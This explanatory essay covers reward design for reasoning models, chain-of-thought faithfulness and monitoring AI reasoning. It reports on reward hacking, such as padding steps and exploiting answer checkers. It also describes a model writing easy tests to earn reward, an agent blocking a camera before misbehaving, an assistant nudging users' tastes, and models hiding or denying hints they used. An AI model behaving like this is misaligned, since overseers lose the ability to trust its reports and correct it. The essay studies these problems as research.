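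This theorem limits what automatic step rewards can achieve. They may help a model learn faster, but if they are accurate and used properly, they train it towards the same behaviour as the outcome reward. If the answer checker has a loophole, the step rewards also train the model towards exploiting it.

### DeepSeek's choice

*DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes how DeepSeek trained DeepSeek-R1-Zero without human examples of reasoning. Using automated checks, DeepSeek rewarded the model only for giving the known answer to a mathematics problem, writing programs that passed their tests, and putting its reasoning and answer in the required format. During training, the model's accuracy on AIME, a mathematics competition for strong high-school students, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. It also began to check its work and try other approaches without being told to.

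DeepSeek tried process reward models early in the project. According to *Modeling Authentic Research Trajectories* (2026), it dropped them because it is hard to define a single step in general reasoning and to judge whether an intermediate step is correct. DeepSeek also found that a learned step reward "inevitably leads to reward hacking" and has to be retrained as the model changes.

The last objection applies equally to learned scorers of *outcomes*, and DeepSeek rejected those for reasoning tasks too. It was therefore choosing mainly between a learned scorer and a fixed rule. In mathematics and programming, a fixed rule can check the final result but seldom the steps. DeepSeek did use learned scorers for helpfulness and safety, which no simple rule can check. In the last stage of training, it used the preference-based scorers only in the final 400 of 1,700 rounds, because longer use could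 lead to reward hacking.

R1-Zero's chains of thought were hard to read and mixed English with Chinese, so when DeepSeek trained the successor, R1, it added a reward for keeping the reasoning in one language. This slightly reduced performance, but DeepSeek accepted the loss to make the reasoning more readable.

If training rewards the average step score, a model could game the scorer by adding easy steps. Solution B in the first table averages 0.79. Adding seven restatements of the question that score 0.99 each would raise the average to 0.93 without removing the doubtful step. Multiplying the scores instead removes the incentive to pad, but a model can then gain by leaving the doubtful step out. Agrawal and colleagues observed the general problem when they trained a model directly on combined step scores. The scores rose while the share of right answers stayed flat.

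*Program Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) proposes replacing the learned step scorer with an ordinary program. Each step declares the kind of input it takes and output it produces, and the program checks that the step complies. Persuasive wording can't influence this check, but a step can have the right form and still be a bad idea.

### When outcome rewards are enough in theory

Three theoretical results seem to disagree about whether a model needs step rewards. Jia and colleagues give the most reassuring one for supporters of outcome rewards. They consider a fixed collection of recorded attempts that shows only the total reward for each attempt, and ask how well an algorithm can recover the rewards of the individual steps. It can do so by comparing totals. If steps A and B together earn 5 points and steps A and C earn 3, then B is worth 2 more than C. With *N* recorded attempts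 of *H* steps each, the error in judging a new policy is at most about

*H*^(3/2) × √(*C* × *k* / *N*),

where *k* depends on how many reward functions are possible and how confident the answer must be. *C* measures coverage. It is the largest ratio between how often the new policy takes a given step in a given situation and how often the recorded attempts did. If *H* doubles and nothing else changes, keeping the same guarantee takes eight times as many attempts. That is a real cost, but far from the exponential growth that many researchers expected.

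The theorem needs two conditions that language models may not meet. The first is good coverage. In a board game, different sequences of moves can lead to the same position, so different attempts share situations. For a language model, the situation is all the text so far, so two solutions that differ in their first word never share a situation after that. Jia and colleagues acknowledge, when discussing one training method, that covering steps is then no easier than covering whole solutions. If a new policy is twice as likely as the old one to choose each of ten steps, it is 2¹⁰, or 1,024, times as likely to produce the whole solution. Process supervision has the same coverage problem, so the theorem doesn't favour it, but neither method gets a useful guarantee.

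The second condition is that the total reward equals the sum of the steps' values. The face-mask solution violates this because it earns full marks even though one of its steps is nonsensical.

Fan and colleagues show how outcome rewards alone can teach a model to check steps. They trained a verifier, a model that judges solutions written by others. The verifier reads a solution, writes out its reasoning, labels each step and predicts whether the final answer is right. The reward depends only on that prediction. After training on 3,200 solutions, a small model's ProcessBench score rose from 60.3 to 85.2, although nobody had labeled the wrong steps for it.

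Their explanation uses information theory, which measures uncertainty in bits (a fair coin toss has one bit). The information about the steps in the verifier's written thoughts is at least

The formula starts with the uncertainty about the outcome before thinking, then subtracts both the uncertainty due to wrong verdicts and the uncertainty about the outcome that would remain if one knew which steps were correct.

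Suppose the first term is 0.9 bits and the verifier is wrong 10% of the time, which makes the second term 0.47. In mathematics, knowing which steps are correct almost determines whether the answer is right, so the third term might be 0.1, and the thoughts must contain at least 0.33 bits about the steps. For an agent that searches the web, every step may be reasonable and the task may still fail because the agent never looked in the right place. If the third term is 0.5, the formula doesn't guarantee that the thoughts contain any information about the steps. The experiments are consistent with this, since the same model improved only from 43.7% to 49.1% at finding the first error in agents' work.

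The effect also depends on the model. One verifier with a weaker tendency to check step by step kept getting better at predicting outcomes while its step labels got worse. Fan and colleagues think it had learned a shortcut for detecting wrong solutions without locating the error.

In *The Paradox of Outcome Optimization*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) start with such shortcuts. They assume that a superficial feature in the training data predicts the reward so well that sound reasoning adds nothing, and that the feature is much easier to learn. They argue that outcome training will then favour the shortcut, and that more data of the same kind won't help. Step rewards would prevent this, provided the shortcut can't also produce steps that pass inspection. That is a strong assumption, because a model that guesses an answer and then writes a convincing derivation would satisfy many graders.

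Chen and colleagues changed the rules in 472 mathematics problems. For example, a question might state that addition comes before multiplication, so that 2 + 3 × 4 equals 20 instead of 14. Under outcome supervision, a 7-billion-weight model's accuracy fell from 79.2% on the original problems to 43.6% on the altered ones, while under process supervision it fell from 81.1% to 73.4%. Two other models showed the same pattern. The "shortcut" here is the normal order of operations, which the models had learned long before they were trained with rewards. The experiment therefore shows that process supervision made the models more likely to follow an unfamiliar rule, but it is weaker evidence on whether outcome rewards create bad habits. Chen and colleagues also note that they tested only small models and that real shortcuts are often subtler.

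| Result | What it assumes | What follows |
|---|---|---|
| Jia and colleagues | The outcome is the sum of the steps' true rewards, and the data cover the steps the new policy will take | Outcome rewards need only moderately more data |
| Fan and colleagues | The correctness of the steps nearly settles the outcome, and the verifier can't predict it without thinking | Outcome rewards teach a verifier to check steps |
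| Chen and colleagues | A shortcut predicts the reward and is easier to learn than sound reasoning | Outcome rewards favour the shortcut |

The results are compatible because they describe different conditions. Fan and colleagues say their effect should weaken when the verifier can predict the outcome from a shortcut, which is close to what Chen and colleagues assume. A developer therefore needs to find out how often unsound work earns full reward on the training tasks. This seldom happens in mathematics with a numerical answer, but it may happen often in the hospital audit, where copying the discharge letter usually works.

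### Comparisons and hybrids from 2026

In *Reward Granularity in RLVR*, Palandye, Glick and Kaul (2026) compared rewarding steps with rewarding right answers on grade-school word problems, using a very small model with half a billion parameters. Their step reward was the share of the model's steps that matched a calculation in the reference solution. Training on steps alone gave 63.7% right answers, and training on outcomes alone gave 53.8%. Mixtures with 90%, 50% and 10% of the weight on steps gave 61.1%, 57.4% and 49.3%, so the 10% mixture did worse than outcomes alone.

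According to the abstract, step rewards also lead to more valid reasoning, but the paper's results show the reverse. On 45 questions, reasoning was valid 22% of the time with step rewards alone and 40% with outcome rewards alone. The mixture with 90% weight on steps did best, at 60%. With so few questions, these differences could be partly chance, but the design of the step reward is also a plausible cause. It compared numbers with a reference and did not check the reasoning that connected them, and the model trained with it wrote long solutions that often contradicted themselves. Rewarding steps improves reasoning only to the extent that the check on each step measures the quality of the reasoning.

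VeriGate, the hybrid that Agrawal and colleagues built, switches between checking answers and scoring steps instead of combining them. When a group of attempts includes both right and wrong answers, only the answer checker counts. When every attempt fails, the answer checker gives GRPO nothing to learn from, so a process reward model scores the steps. Each step's credit is its own score plus those of all later steps, compared with the group average. This raised average accuracy over six mathematics tests by about 20% for a model with 1.5 billion weights and 12% for one with 7 billion.

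In line with DeepSeek's concern, the design doesn't use the learned scorer on problems where a reliable check is informative. It also reduces one kind of gaming, since raising the credit of every step in the group by the same amount has no effect. But a single solution padded with easy, high-scoring steps would still get a larger total. The design also relies on the scorer for the hardest problems, where Agrawal and colleagues found its scores least trustworthy. On the hardest of the three datasets they examined, many correct solutions scored low.

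Step scores can be useful without being used in training. *A Strong MoE Is All You Need for Process Supervision* describes a procedure where the scorer finds the weakest step in a finished solution and the model rewrites everything from there. The model's weights don't change, so it can't learn the scorer's weaknesses.

### The safety argument for supervising process

Andreas Stuhlmüller and Jungwon Byun of Ought gave the best-known safety argument for process supervision in "Supervise process, not outcomes" (2022). A system rewarded only for results may learn to achieve them by methods that nobody approved. Getting more answers right doesn't prevent this, because those methods also produce high scores.

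Uesato and colleagues illustrate the mechanism with an assistant that is rewarded when users are satisfied. Over many conversations, it could nudge people towards tastes that are easier to satisfy. Their ratings would rise, and training would reinforce the nudges. If supervisors instead rated each action on its merits when the assistant took it, a nudge might still change people's tastes, but the higher ratings that came later would add nothing to the assistant's reward, so training would not reinforce the nudge for producing them. The alternative is to penalise manipulation, which works only when somebody can detect it.

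Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025) turned this idea into a training method called MONA, short for "myopic optimization with non-myopic approval". In ordinary reinforcement learning, an action at step *t* gets credit for the reward at that step and every later one, *r*ₜ + *r*ₜ₊₁ + … + *r*_H. Under MONA, it gets credit only for *r*ₜ plus an overseer's approval of the action. The overseer can look as far ahead as they like when judging where the action is likely to lead, but the algorithm never passes back any reward for where it actually led.

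In one experiment with the training method MONA, a language model first wrote tests for a program and then wrote a program to pass them. Ordinary training taught the model to write tests that were too easy, because easy tests led to reward at the second step. MONA rewarded the tests only according to the overseer's judgment of them, and the model wrote better ones. In a simple grid world, ordinary training led an agent to block a camera before misbehaving, and MONA prevented this too. The overseers did not have to recognise either trick for MONA to work.

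These results support the safety argument as it applies to plans that take several steps, though only in small, artificial settings. MONA gives no protection if a single action can fool the overseer, or if the overseer approves actions according to how they turned out.

Automatic step labels therefore don't provide this protection, even though researchers call them process supervision. They score a step by how often its continuations end in a high reward, so the first move of a successful manipulation would score well. Even PRM800K's labellers could see the correct final answer, although they judged each step themselves. The safety argument applies when supervisors judge actions on their merits, and much of what goes by the name of process supervision doesn't do that. (Grading a model's private reasoning carries a separate risk, that the model learns to write what the grader wants to read.)

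The main objection to rewarding good steps is that it can't take a system much beyond what its supervisors understand. Uesato and colleagues give the example of chip design. A system trained on outcomes can look for layouts that use less power and space, whether or not anyone can explain why they work, while a system trained on process would need supervisors who know chip design in detail. DeepSeek makes a related argument that training on human examples caps a model's performance and keeps it from finding better, non-human ways to reason.

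DeepSeek's complaint is about imitation. Rewarding steps is less restrictive because a supervisor only has to recognise a good step, which is often easier than thinking of it. Supervisors can also use AI assistance to evaluate steps they would not understand alone. They can study past results and revise what they approve of, as long as the reward for an action never depends on that action's own results. But some of the best steps will go unrewarded because nobody can see their value in advance, even with help.

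How much this matters depends on the task. A program that compares a mathematical answer with the known one is hard to manipulate, so limiting a model to steps its supervisors understand would sacrifice a lot of ability for little gain in safety. An agent that deals with customers for months can influence the people who rate it, and the company should worry about clever moves that no supervisor would have approved. Uesato and colleagues similarly recommend outcome feedback where the measure of success is reliable and complete, and process feedback elsewhere.

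## Does a written chain of thought show how the answer was reached?

Supervisors who score a model's steps, or read them for signs of trouble, learn about its process only if those steps contributed to the answer. A model that writes "so the perimeter is 30" is also processing the question directly, using what it learned in training, and might have given the same answer without the steps. Still, the steps usually look as though they contributed, because they come before the answer and lead up to it.

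### Plausible, operative and complete records

Suppose a model has to find the perimeter of a right triangle with legs of 5 and 12 centimetres. It writes that the longest side is √(25 + 144) = 13, so the perimeter is 5 + 12 + 13 = 30. This reasoning is plausible because a reader who knows some geometry would accept it. It is causally operative if the written steps affected the answer, in which case changing the 13 to 14 would probably change the answer to 31. It is complete if it mentions everything that made a difference to the answer. If the model had memorised this well-known triangle, it could have written the same text without the text being causally operative or complete.

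A chain of thought can also be incomplete even when the model uses it to reach the answer. *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2025) describes a version of the triangle question whose prompt includes the false line "5 cm + 12 cm + 13 cm = 32 cm". A model may copy the 32 into its last step with no mention of its source. The steps still lead to the answer, but a reader can't tell from them why the sum is wrong.

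Barez and colleagues call a chain of thought faithful only if its reasoning is also sound. Requiring soundness seems unnecessary here, because we learn more about how a model reached its answer from an accurate record of muddled reasoning than from a sound derivation the model didn't use.

Researchers can occasionally compare a model's account of its reasoning with its computation. Barez and colleagues cite a study that traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59. Part of the network worked like a lookup table, adding "something near 36" to "something near 60", while other parts calculated the sum. When the researchers asked the model how it had got the answer, it described the school method of adding the digits and carrying the one. Such tracing is laborious, so most tests of faithfulness don't examine the network's internals. Instead, researchers change the question or the written reasoning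 and see whether the answer changes.

### Planting a hint

In the best-known test, researchers ask a model a multiple-choice question and note its answer, say B. They then ask again with a hint added, such as "A Stanford professor thinks the answer is D". If the model switches to D, the hint probably caused the change, and the researchers check whether the chain of thought mentions the hint.

Miles Turpin and colleagues made this approach famous in *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2023). In one version, they put the right answer in the same position in every worked example in the prompt. GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0 often picked that position for the new question and wrote detailed arguments for it without mentioning the pattern. Across a suite of tasks, biased prompts lowered accuracy by as much as 36%. The forum essay *the case for CoT unfaithfulness is overstated* explains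 the logic of the test. If two prompts differ only in the planted pattern, and the answers differ while the reasoning never mentions the pattern, then it can't be true that the question shapes the reasoning and the reasoning alone shapes the answer.

Those models wrote out reasoning only because the prompt told them to. *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), by Yanda Chen and colleagues at Anthropic, tested models trained to reason. When a hint changed the answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned it about 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 about 39%. A study by James Chua and Owain Evans found that R1 mentioned hints 59% of the time, compared with 7% for DeepSeek-V3, an ordinary model from the same company. Training a model to reason apparently makes it mention hints more often, but R1's rates in the two studies differ by 20 points, so neither is a fixed property of the model.

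Faithfulness scores depend heavily on the type of hint. According to METR's *CoT May Be Highly Informative Despite "Unfaithfulness"* (2025), Anthropic's own evaluation scored Claude 3.7 Sonnet at 60% when the hint was an expert's opinion and 0% when it was a piece of code that seemed to grade the answer. METR also found that small changes in how a hint was presented moved the scores. *Can We Trust AI Explanations?* (2026) describes earlier findings that some reasoning models went beyond omitting the hint and wrote that they saw none in the question, while demonstrably using one.

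METR found a flaw in an early version of the test. Anthropic had taken questions that the model got wrong, added a hint to the right answer, and assumed that the model had used the hint whenever it then answered correctly. METR gave Claude 3.7 Sonnet 198 hard science questions twice, without hints. It missed 52 the first time and got 16 of those (31%) right the second time.

Counting correct answers that didn't depend on the hint can lower the score substantially. Suppose a model is given a hint on 100 questions it previously missed. It now answers 60 correctly, and its reasoning mentions the hint in 20 of those cases. The naive score is 20 out of 60, or 33%. But if the model gets 31% right whenever it ignores the hint, only about 42 of the 60 correct answers used it, and the corrected score is 20 out of 42, or 48%. Chen's team did correct for random guessing, though METR notes that the correction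 may be too small when a model has narrowed the choice to two or three options.

A judge, usually another model, also has to decide whether a chain of thought mentions the hint. In *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, Zaman and Srivastava (2025) repeated the test on three small models and classed at least 80% of the switched answers as unfaithful. Measured against their own labels, the judge found only 31% of the real mentions, and only 36% of the mentions it reported were real. The missed and false mentions nearly cancel in the total, because the judge reports about 86 mentions for every 100 real ones (0.31 ÷ 0.36). The overall rate may therefore be roughly right even though most reported mentions are wrong.

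### Cutting and corrupting the reasoning

A chain of thought that leaves out a hint the model used is incomplete. To find out whether the model relies on the text it does write, researchers have to change that text. *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (Lanham, Chen and colleagues, 2023) tested this with a model of 175 billion parameters and eight sets of multiple-choice questions. The chains of thought averaged four sentences. The researchers cut each one off after the first sentence, then after the second, and so on. Each time, they had the model answer immediately, and they counted how often that answer matched the one it gave after the full text. If the answer no longer changes after the first sentence, the later sentences didn't produce it.

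They also planted mistakes in the model's reasoning. In one question, 30% of the inhabitants of an imaginary country own a television, and 24% of those own at least four. The model had correctly worked out that 24% of 30% is 7.2%. The researchers changed the 24 to 20 and let the model continue. It calculated 6%, which was not among the options, and chose 4.67%, although the correct 7.2% was also listed and was slightly nearer to 6%.

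The table gives results for four of the eight sets. The sensitivity scores range from 0 (the change never affected the answer) to 1 (it always did).

| Questions | Accuracy without reasoning | Accuracy with reasoning | Sensitivity to cuts | Sensitivity to mistakes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Algebra word problems | 28% | 43% | 0.44 | 0.52 |
| Logic | 42% | 43% | 0.26 | 0.31 |
| Choosing how a text continues | 71% | 66% | 0.12 | 0.23 |
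| Easy school science | 96% | 96% | 0.02 | 0.07 |

The written reasoning had little effect on the answers to easy science questions, but it changed the answers to algebra questions more than 60% of the time. The logic questions were unusual because the reasoning often changed the answer but hardly improved accuracy.

Lanham and colleagues tested two other ways in which the text might help while its content was a sham. One possibility was that extra tokens simply gave the network more room to compute, so they replaced the reasoning with rows of dots. Accuracy did not rise. Another was that the model had hidden information in its choice of words, so they had a second model paraphrase the reasoning. Accuracy stayed about the same. (Other researchers have since trained models that do benefit from meaningless filler, so the first result does not hold for every model.)

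The cutting test can miss steps that the model used, because networks often have several routes to the same answer, and when one fails another can take over. If a researcher deletes the line "144 = 12 × 12" and the model still says that the square root of 144 is 12, the line may have been unused, or it may have been one of two working routes. Altered reasoning may also be so unlike the training data that the model behaves oddly for that reason alone. And the result depends on how much the researchers remove. *Mechanistic Evidence for Faithfulness Decay in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2026) reports that corrupting a single late step had little effect in solutions that ended in the right answer. In Lanham's algebra problems, by contrast, the model seldom reached its final answer before the last two steps. The two findings are compatible if a model can recover from one bad late step by using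 the good ones before it, which it cannot do after a cut near the start.

### Reversing the question

Planted hints and doctored reasoning are artificial. In *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in the Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025), Arcuschin, Janiak and colleagues used pairs of ordinary questions, such as whether one place is south of another and whether the second is south of the first. Exactly one answer in each pair should be yes.

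Gemini 2.5 Flash, for instance, was asked whether the Ajay River in India is south of the Salar de Arizaro, a salt flat in Argentina. It reasoned that India is in the northern hemisphere and Argentina in the southern, and said no. When asked whether the salt flat is south of the river, it argued that "south of" means little for places on different continents, and said no again. It answered no in 198 of 200 attempts at the first question and 126 of 200 at the second. Either argument might seem sound on its own, but a model that applied the first argument to the second question would have answered yes.

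The researchers ran 4,834 such pairs through 15 leading models, with ten answers to each question. They counted a pair as unfaithful only if accuracy on the two versions differed by at least 50 percentage points, the model leaned towards yes or no across that group of questions, and its errors went in that direction. GPT-4o-mini had the highest rate, at 13%. DeepSeek-R1 had 0.37%, Gemini 2.5 Pro 0.14%, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet with a short reasoning allowance 0.04% (two pairs).

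These low rates for reasoning models are encouraging, and they contrast sharply with the hint results for two of the same models. But they are minimum estimates, because they exclude milder inconsistencies and any cases where a model answers both questions correctly but writes reasons that played no part in its answers. More reasoning did not always help. When allowed to reason at much greater length, Claude 3.7 Sonnet did slightly worse, because it invented grounds for a yes or a no on some questions it had previously declined to answer for lack of information.

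The models may not have been rationalising, because rewording a question might lead a model to recall different facts. The chain of thought could then reflect the model's actual reasoning and still reach a different answer. Arcuschin and colleagues concede this, but they found that the network's activations partly encoded the lean towards yes or no before the reasoning began. They also saw models keep the facts the same and change the standard of argument, as Gemini did with the salt flat, which a difference in recall does not easily explain.

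### Do larger models rely on their reasoning more?

Lanham and colleagues found that larger models often relied less on their written reasoning. On seven of their eight sets of questions, a model with 13 billion parameters changed its answer after reasoning more often than one with 175 billion. On addition problems, larger models also relied less on the written reasoning, and all the models relied on it less when the sums were easier. If that trend continued, the written reasoning of the most capable models would reveal the least about how they reached their answers.

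Xin (2026), in *Does Chain-of-Thought Reliance Follow a Scaling Law?*, reports the opposite. Four boxes hold the letters A to D, and the model must give their final order after between 2 and 24 swaps, writing out the full order after each one. Suppose the order is B, A, C, D after the first swap. Xin replaces this line in the model's text with a wrong but possible order, D, A, C, B, and lets the model continue. If the next instruction is to swap the contents of boxes 2 and 3, a model that relies on its text writes D, C, A, B, while one that keeps track internally writes B, C, A, D.

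In this design, researchers know the correct state at every step and the exact consequence of each edit. The other tests use ordinary questions, where nobody knows what the network did, so nobody can say for certain what a faithful record would contain.

Xin tested 25 openly available models from four families. In the Qwen3 family, the smallest models, with 0.6 billion weights, followed the edit 16% to 18% of the time, and the largest, with 14 billion, followed it 97% to 100% of the time. In two other families, larger models also followed edits more often. Much of the rise comes from competence, since a model that can't track the boxes can't carry an error forward correctly either. But when Xin looked only at problems where the model's own unedited steps had been right up to that point, the larger models among those that could do the task still followed edits more often.

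The two studies are consistent once we account for no-CoT capability, meaning what a model can do without writing any reasoning first. On problems with four or more swaps, the capable models averaged 4.1% correct when they had to answer immediately. Guessing among the 24 possible arrangements would get about 4.2%, so the models needed the text to do better than chance. Most of Lanham's questions were easy enough for the largest model to answer without any text. A larger model can sometimes answer without text where a smaller one needs it. There are signs of this on the shortest problems, which have two swaps. Immediate answers from the post-trained Qwen3 models improved from 9% correct at the smallest size to 58% at the largest. Xin expects reliance on short chains to fall eventually for that reason.

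Oliver Bentham and colleagues (2024) repeated Lanham's approach with three families of models. According to Xin's summary, they found that small models looked much less unfaithful after a correction for their tendency to favour particular answer options. The corrected measure also closely followed accuracy, so it may reflect ability as much as faithfulness.

Xin's result is a good reason to reject the idea that larger models inevitably stop using what they write. It is weaker evidence about the leading systems of late 2026, because those are probably far larger than 14 billion weights and Xin switched off Qwen3's long reasoning mode. The box task also leaves a model almost no choice but to use what it has written, since each line contains everything needed for the next one and the model could undo the edit only by starting again from the first swap. Another study that Xin cites found that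 larger models recover from planted errors more often than smaller ones in mathematics, where the question usually contains enough information to redo a faulty calculation.

### Is an incomplete record misleading?

Barez and colleagues conclude from the hint tests, the silent corrections and the traced computations that a chain of thought should not count as an explanation without further checks. A transformer, the type of network behind these models, does many things in parallel, so a text that describes one sequence of steps is at best a selective summary, and the model may write whichever summary sounds most reasonable. They looked at 1,000 recent papers that used chains of thought and estimated that 244 treated them as a way to interpret the model, including 16 of 42 papers on medical AI. They accept that the text is useful for communication and can help an expert check an answer, but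 they worry that a doctor might read a textbook justification and assume that the system weighed the factors it mentions.

Zaman and Srivastava reply that leaving out an influence is different from misreporting it, since nobody expects a summary to list every influence. They applied two other tests to chains of thought that had failed the hint test. The first replaced the whole chain with three dots, and in many settings more than 20% of the failures passed because the answer changed. The second trained the model to unlearn a single step and checked whether its answer changed. One model passed the second test often and the first less often, while another did the reverse. The tests evidently measure different properties, and a headline that a model is "80% unfaithful" reflects only one of them.

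Their second argument is less convincing. They generated 128 responses to each question and estimated the probability that at least one in a batch of 16 would mention the hint. For one model and the professor hint, this probability approached 90%, which they take as a sign that the model was summarising rather than concealing. But a 13% chance of a mention in each response would produce about the same result, since 1 − 0.87¹⁶ is about 89%. For hints in metadata or formatting, the probability stayed almost flat, and they argue that chance alone would not produce such different curves. It could if the chance of a mention in each response differed between hints. At 0.5% per response, the probability for 16 responses is only 8%. A user also normally gets one response and can't know whether the other 15 would have mentioned the hint.

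The third argument rests on experiments by Zaman and Srivastava, who mixed inputs to separate a hint's direct effect on the answer from its effect through the reasoning. In an invented example, a model gives the hinted option a 10% probability when it sees neither the hint nor any reasoning influenced by it. If adding the hint but keeping the original reasoning raises the probability to 30%, the direct effect is 20 points. If leaving out the hint but inserting the reasoning that the model wrote under its influence raises the probability from 10% to 60%, the effect through the reasoning is 50 points. In the real experiments with the professor hint, all three small models showed a clear effect through the reasoning, even when the reasoning never mentioned the professor.

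So the written reasoning helped produce the answer, but that hardly makes it a good explanation. The hint skewed the reasoning, which then changed the answer, and the reader saw only the reasoning.

METR instead defends chains of thought as a tool, like scratch paper, and expects them to be informative when the model needs them. The standard hints are so simple that a model can use them without writing out any reasoning, so METR wrote 131 clues of varying difficulty. An easy clue states the answer outright. A harder one might be an email that gives the answer as four more than the solution to a riddle about a donkey eating pasta. The questions were mathematics problems that the model had failed in ten out of ten attempts, and their answers were whole numbers, so lucky guesses were very unlikely.

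METR also used a looser definition of faithfulness, which requires only that the reasoning show every major step from clue to answer. If the clue is "7 + 8 × 2", a model might write that it dreamed of multiplying 8 by 2, then wonder what 16 plus 7 is, and answer 23. This is unfaithful under the usual definition because the model made up the dream, but it meets METR's looser one because the steps are visible. Among 21,272 runs with clues that the models could not decipher without reasoning, METR found only three where a model plausibly neither showed the major steps nor mentioned the clue. A second model that read the reasoning without seeing the clue could also usually tell when the first had used a clue, even for easy clues where the reasoning was unfaithful.

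These results are strong but apply to a narrow situation. Claude 3.7 Sonnet normally ignored many of the clues more than 85% of the time, so METR used an unnatural prompt that pressed the models to use them. This may also have made the models more likely to mention using them. METR says that simple behaviour, such as taking a protected characteristic into account when judging a CV, may leave no trace in the chain of thought.

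That example does much to settle the dispute. A hiring model can mark down an applicant for having a foreign name without writing out any reasoning about it. Its chain of thought can therefore be fluent and help produce the answer, yet never mention the name. Someone who wants to know why the model rejected this applicant has reason to share the caution of Barez and colleagues, and would learn more by resubmitting the CV with a different name. Someone who fears that an agent is planning a long act of sabotage has better reason to read its chain of thought, because such a plan is hard to carry out without written reasoning. Neither side's evidence supports trusting or ignoring a chain of thought in every task.

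### How well do people know their own reasons?

People do poorly on the hint test too. *Telling More Than We Can Know* (Nisbett and Wilson, 1977) describes an experiment that the psychologist Norman Maier published in 1931. Participants had to tie together the ends of two cords that hung from a ceiling, too far apart for anyone to hold one and reach the other. When they had been stuck for several minutes, Maier walked past and casually set one cord swinging. Typically within 45 seconds, they tied a weight to a cord, swung it like a pendulum and caught it.

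Maier then asked them how they had thought of it. Some said it had just dawned on them. A professor of psychology described imagining monkeys swinging from trees. Even after persistent questioning, slightly less than a third mentioned the swinging cord. Maier had also shown some participants a useless hint beforehand, by twirling a weight on a cord. All of them said the useless hint had helped and the real one had not.

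In another study, Nisbett and a colleague gave people a harmless pill before a series of electric shocks and told them it would cause palpitations and trembling. These participants put up with four times as much current as others, presumably because they blamed the pill for their symptoms. Only 3 of 12 said they had made that connection. A typical explanation was that the participant had built radios as a boy and had perhaps got used to shocks.

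Nisbett and Wilson concluded that people asked for their reasons often apply a general theory about what usually causes such behaviour, as an observer would, instead of looking inward. Such explanations are right when the real cause is both noticeable and plausible. This resembles Claude's account of carrying the one, and it may help explain why models mention a professor's opinion more readily than a line of metadata. Critics replied that Nisbett and Wilson had never properly defined the mental processes that people supposedly can't report, and that a reanalysis of one of their experiments showed that participants had some access to their reasons. The evidence better supports the claim that people are often wrong about their reasons than the claim that they never know them.

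Zerilli, Knott and colleagues (2019), in *Transparency in Algorithmic and Human Decision-Making*, use findings of this sort to argue that critics hold AI to an unrealistically high standard. A judge or loan officer gives reasons for a decision, and nobody demands a description of the brain activity behind them. Those reasons may leave out a first impression that the official isn't aware of. Zerilli and colleagues argue that if we accept such reasons from people, we should accept comparable ones from machines.

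Hill, in *Against the Double Standard Argument in AI Ethics*, rejects this conclusion and reduces the argument to two premises: opaque AI systems are at least as transparent as people, and if they are, it is a mistake to demand that they be more transparent. The second premise is doubtful even if the first is true. We might also want better explanations from officials, and accept the ones we get because nothing better is available. Günther and Kasirzadeh, in *Algorithmic and human decision making*, also hold that some situations justify a higher standard for algorithms.

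People and models also differ in what they report. Maier's participants explained something they had already done, whereas a model writes its chain of thought before its answer and uses it as input. That makes a chain of thought closer to thinking aloud, which psychologists generally trust more than explanations after the event. This favours the model when it needs the written reasoning to do the task. But long experience has taught us what tends to bias a tired or prejudiced official, and we know much less about what might sway a network. A model's quirk can also affect many more cases than one official's, because every copy of the model has it.

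The biggest difference between a judge and a model is that we can test the model's explanation more thoroughly when we doubt it. A court can't have the same judge decide a case again with only the defendant's name changed, because the judge would remember it. A developer can run that test on a model thousands of times, and can also edit the model's reasoning halfway through.

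## Is an incomplete reasoning record still useful for oversight, and does grading it spoil it?

To stop its AI agent from sending money to a fraudster, a bank needs only enough warning to block the payment, not a complete account of the agent's computation. A chain of thought may give that warning even if it fails the faithfulness tests, and passing them doesn't guarantee that it will be useful to its reader.

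*Monitoring Monitorability* (Guan, Wang and colleagues, OpenAI, December 2025) studies monitorability, meaning what a given monitor can detect, instead of faithfulness. If a model reasons faithfully in French, its reasoning doesn't help a monitor that can't read French.

A record can also be unfaithful but perfectly monitorable. *Open Sourcing Monitorability Evaluations* (Guan et al., 2026) gives the example of a model that does long multiplication without writing down that 2 × 2 = 4. Its chain of thought omits a step, but a monitor that knows 2 × 2 = 4 can still follow it. OpenAI cares about faithfulness only where it affects monitoring, because complete faithfulness is more than a monitor needs and may be impossible to measure.

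Monitorability is always relative to a particular property. In the earlier hiring example, a monitor reading the chain of thought could easily predict the rejection but could not detect that the applicant's foreign name caused it.

### When monitors fail and succeed for other reasons

A monitor's failure doesn't prove that the record was unfaithful. Li and colleagues, whose jury accepted the mistaken claim about null characters, also looked for evidence that the traces reflected the model's computation. They trained a simple classifier to detect from DeepSeek-14B's activations whether the model's reasoning identified a vulnerability. They then replaced the part of the activations the classifier relied on with its average value and had the model analyse the programs again.

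The model's verdict changed on 15 of 59 programs, compared with between 5 and 11 when the researchers did the same to randomly chosen parts of the activations. The intervention also removed the statement that the program was vulnerable from 13 of the 27 analyses that had contained it. These differences are modest, but they suggest that the network represented this step of the written reasoning internally and that the representation affected the answer.

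The jury still did badly. Its verdicts fully matched the human reviewer's on 42% of the model's analyses. Calling every analysis correct would have matched on 53%. A second human expert, who saw what the jury saw, agreed with the first reviewer far more often than the jury agreed with either of them. Stricter instructions didn't help, because the jury then rejected nearly everything. The problem was the monitor, but a developer who blamed the trace might have spent months making it longer and more explicit.

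A monitor's success is equally weak evidence of faithfulness. In the same researchers' study of hints from a supposed expert, the monitor was right in all 22 cases, but the final answers alone were enough to identify them. The researchers also tried seven times to locate the hint's effect inside the network by copying activations from a run without the hint into a run with it, but no attempt isolated a compact mechanism. Most of the traces (73%) mentioned the expert, but that doesn't show that the expert's opinion influenced the answer in the way the trace described.

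*Analyzing and Improving Chain-of-Thought Monitorability Through Information Theory* argues that a chain of thought can help a monitor only if it carries information about the output. Even then, the monitor may fail to extract the information, or may extract it and judge it badly.

Li and colleagues propose that anyone who makes a claim about oversight should attach a short "licensing statement". It names the property claimed and the record examined, then marks each link the claim needs as supported, unsupported or assumed. The possible links run from the model's computation to its trace, from the trace to the output, and from both to the monitor's verdict. If all the needed links are supported, the evidence licenses the conclusion. If some are assumed and none is unsupported, the conclusion is conditional.

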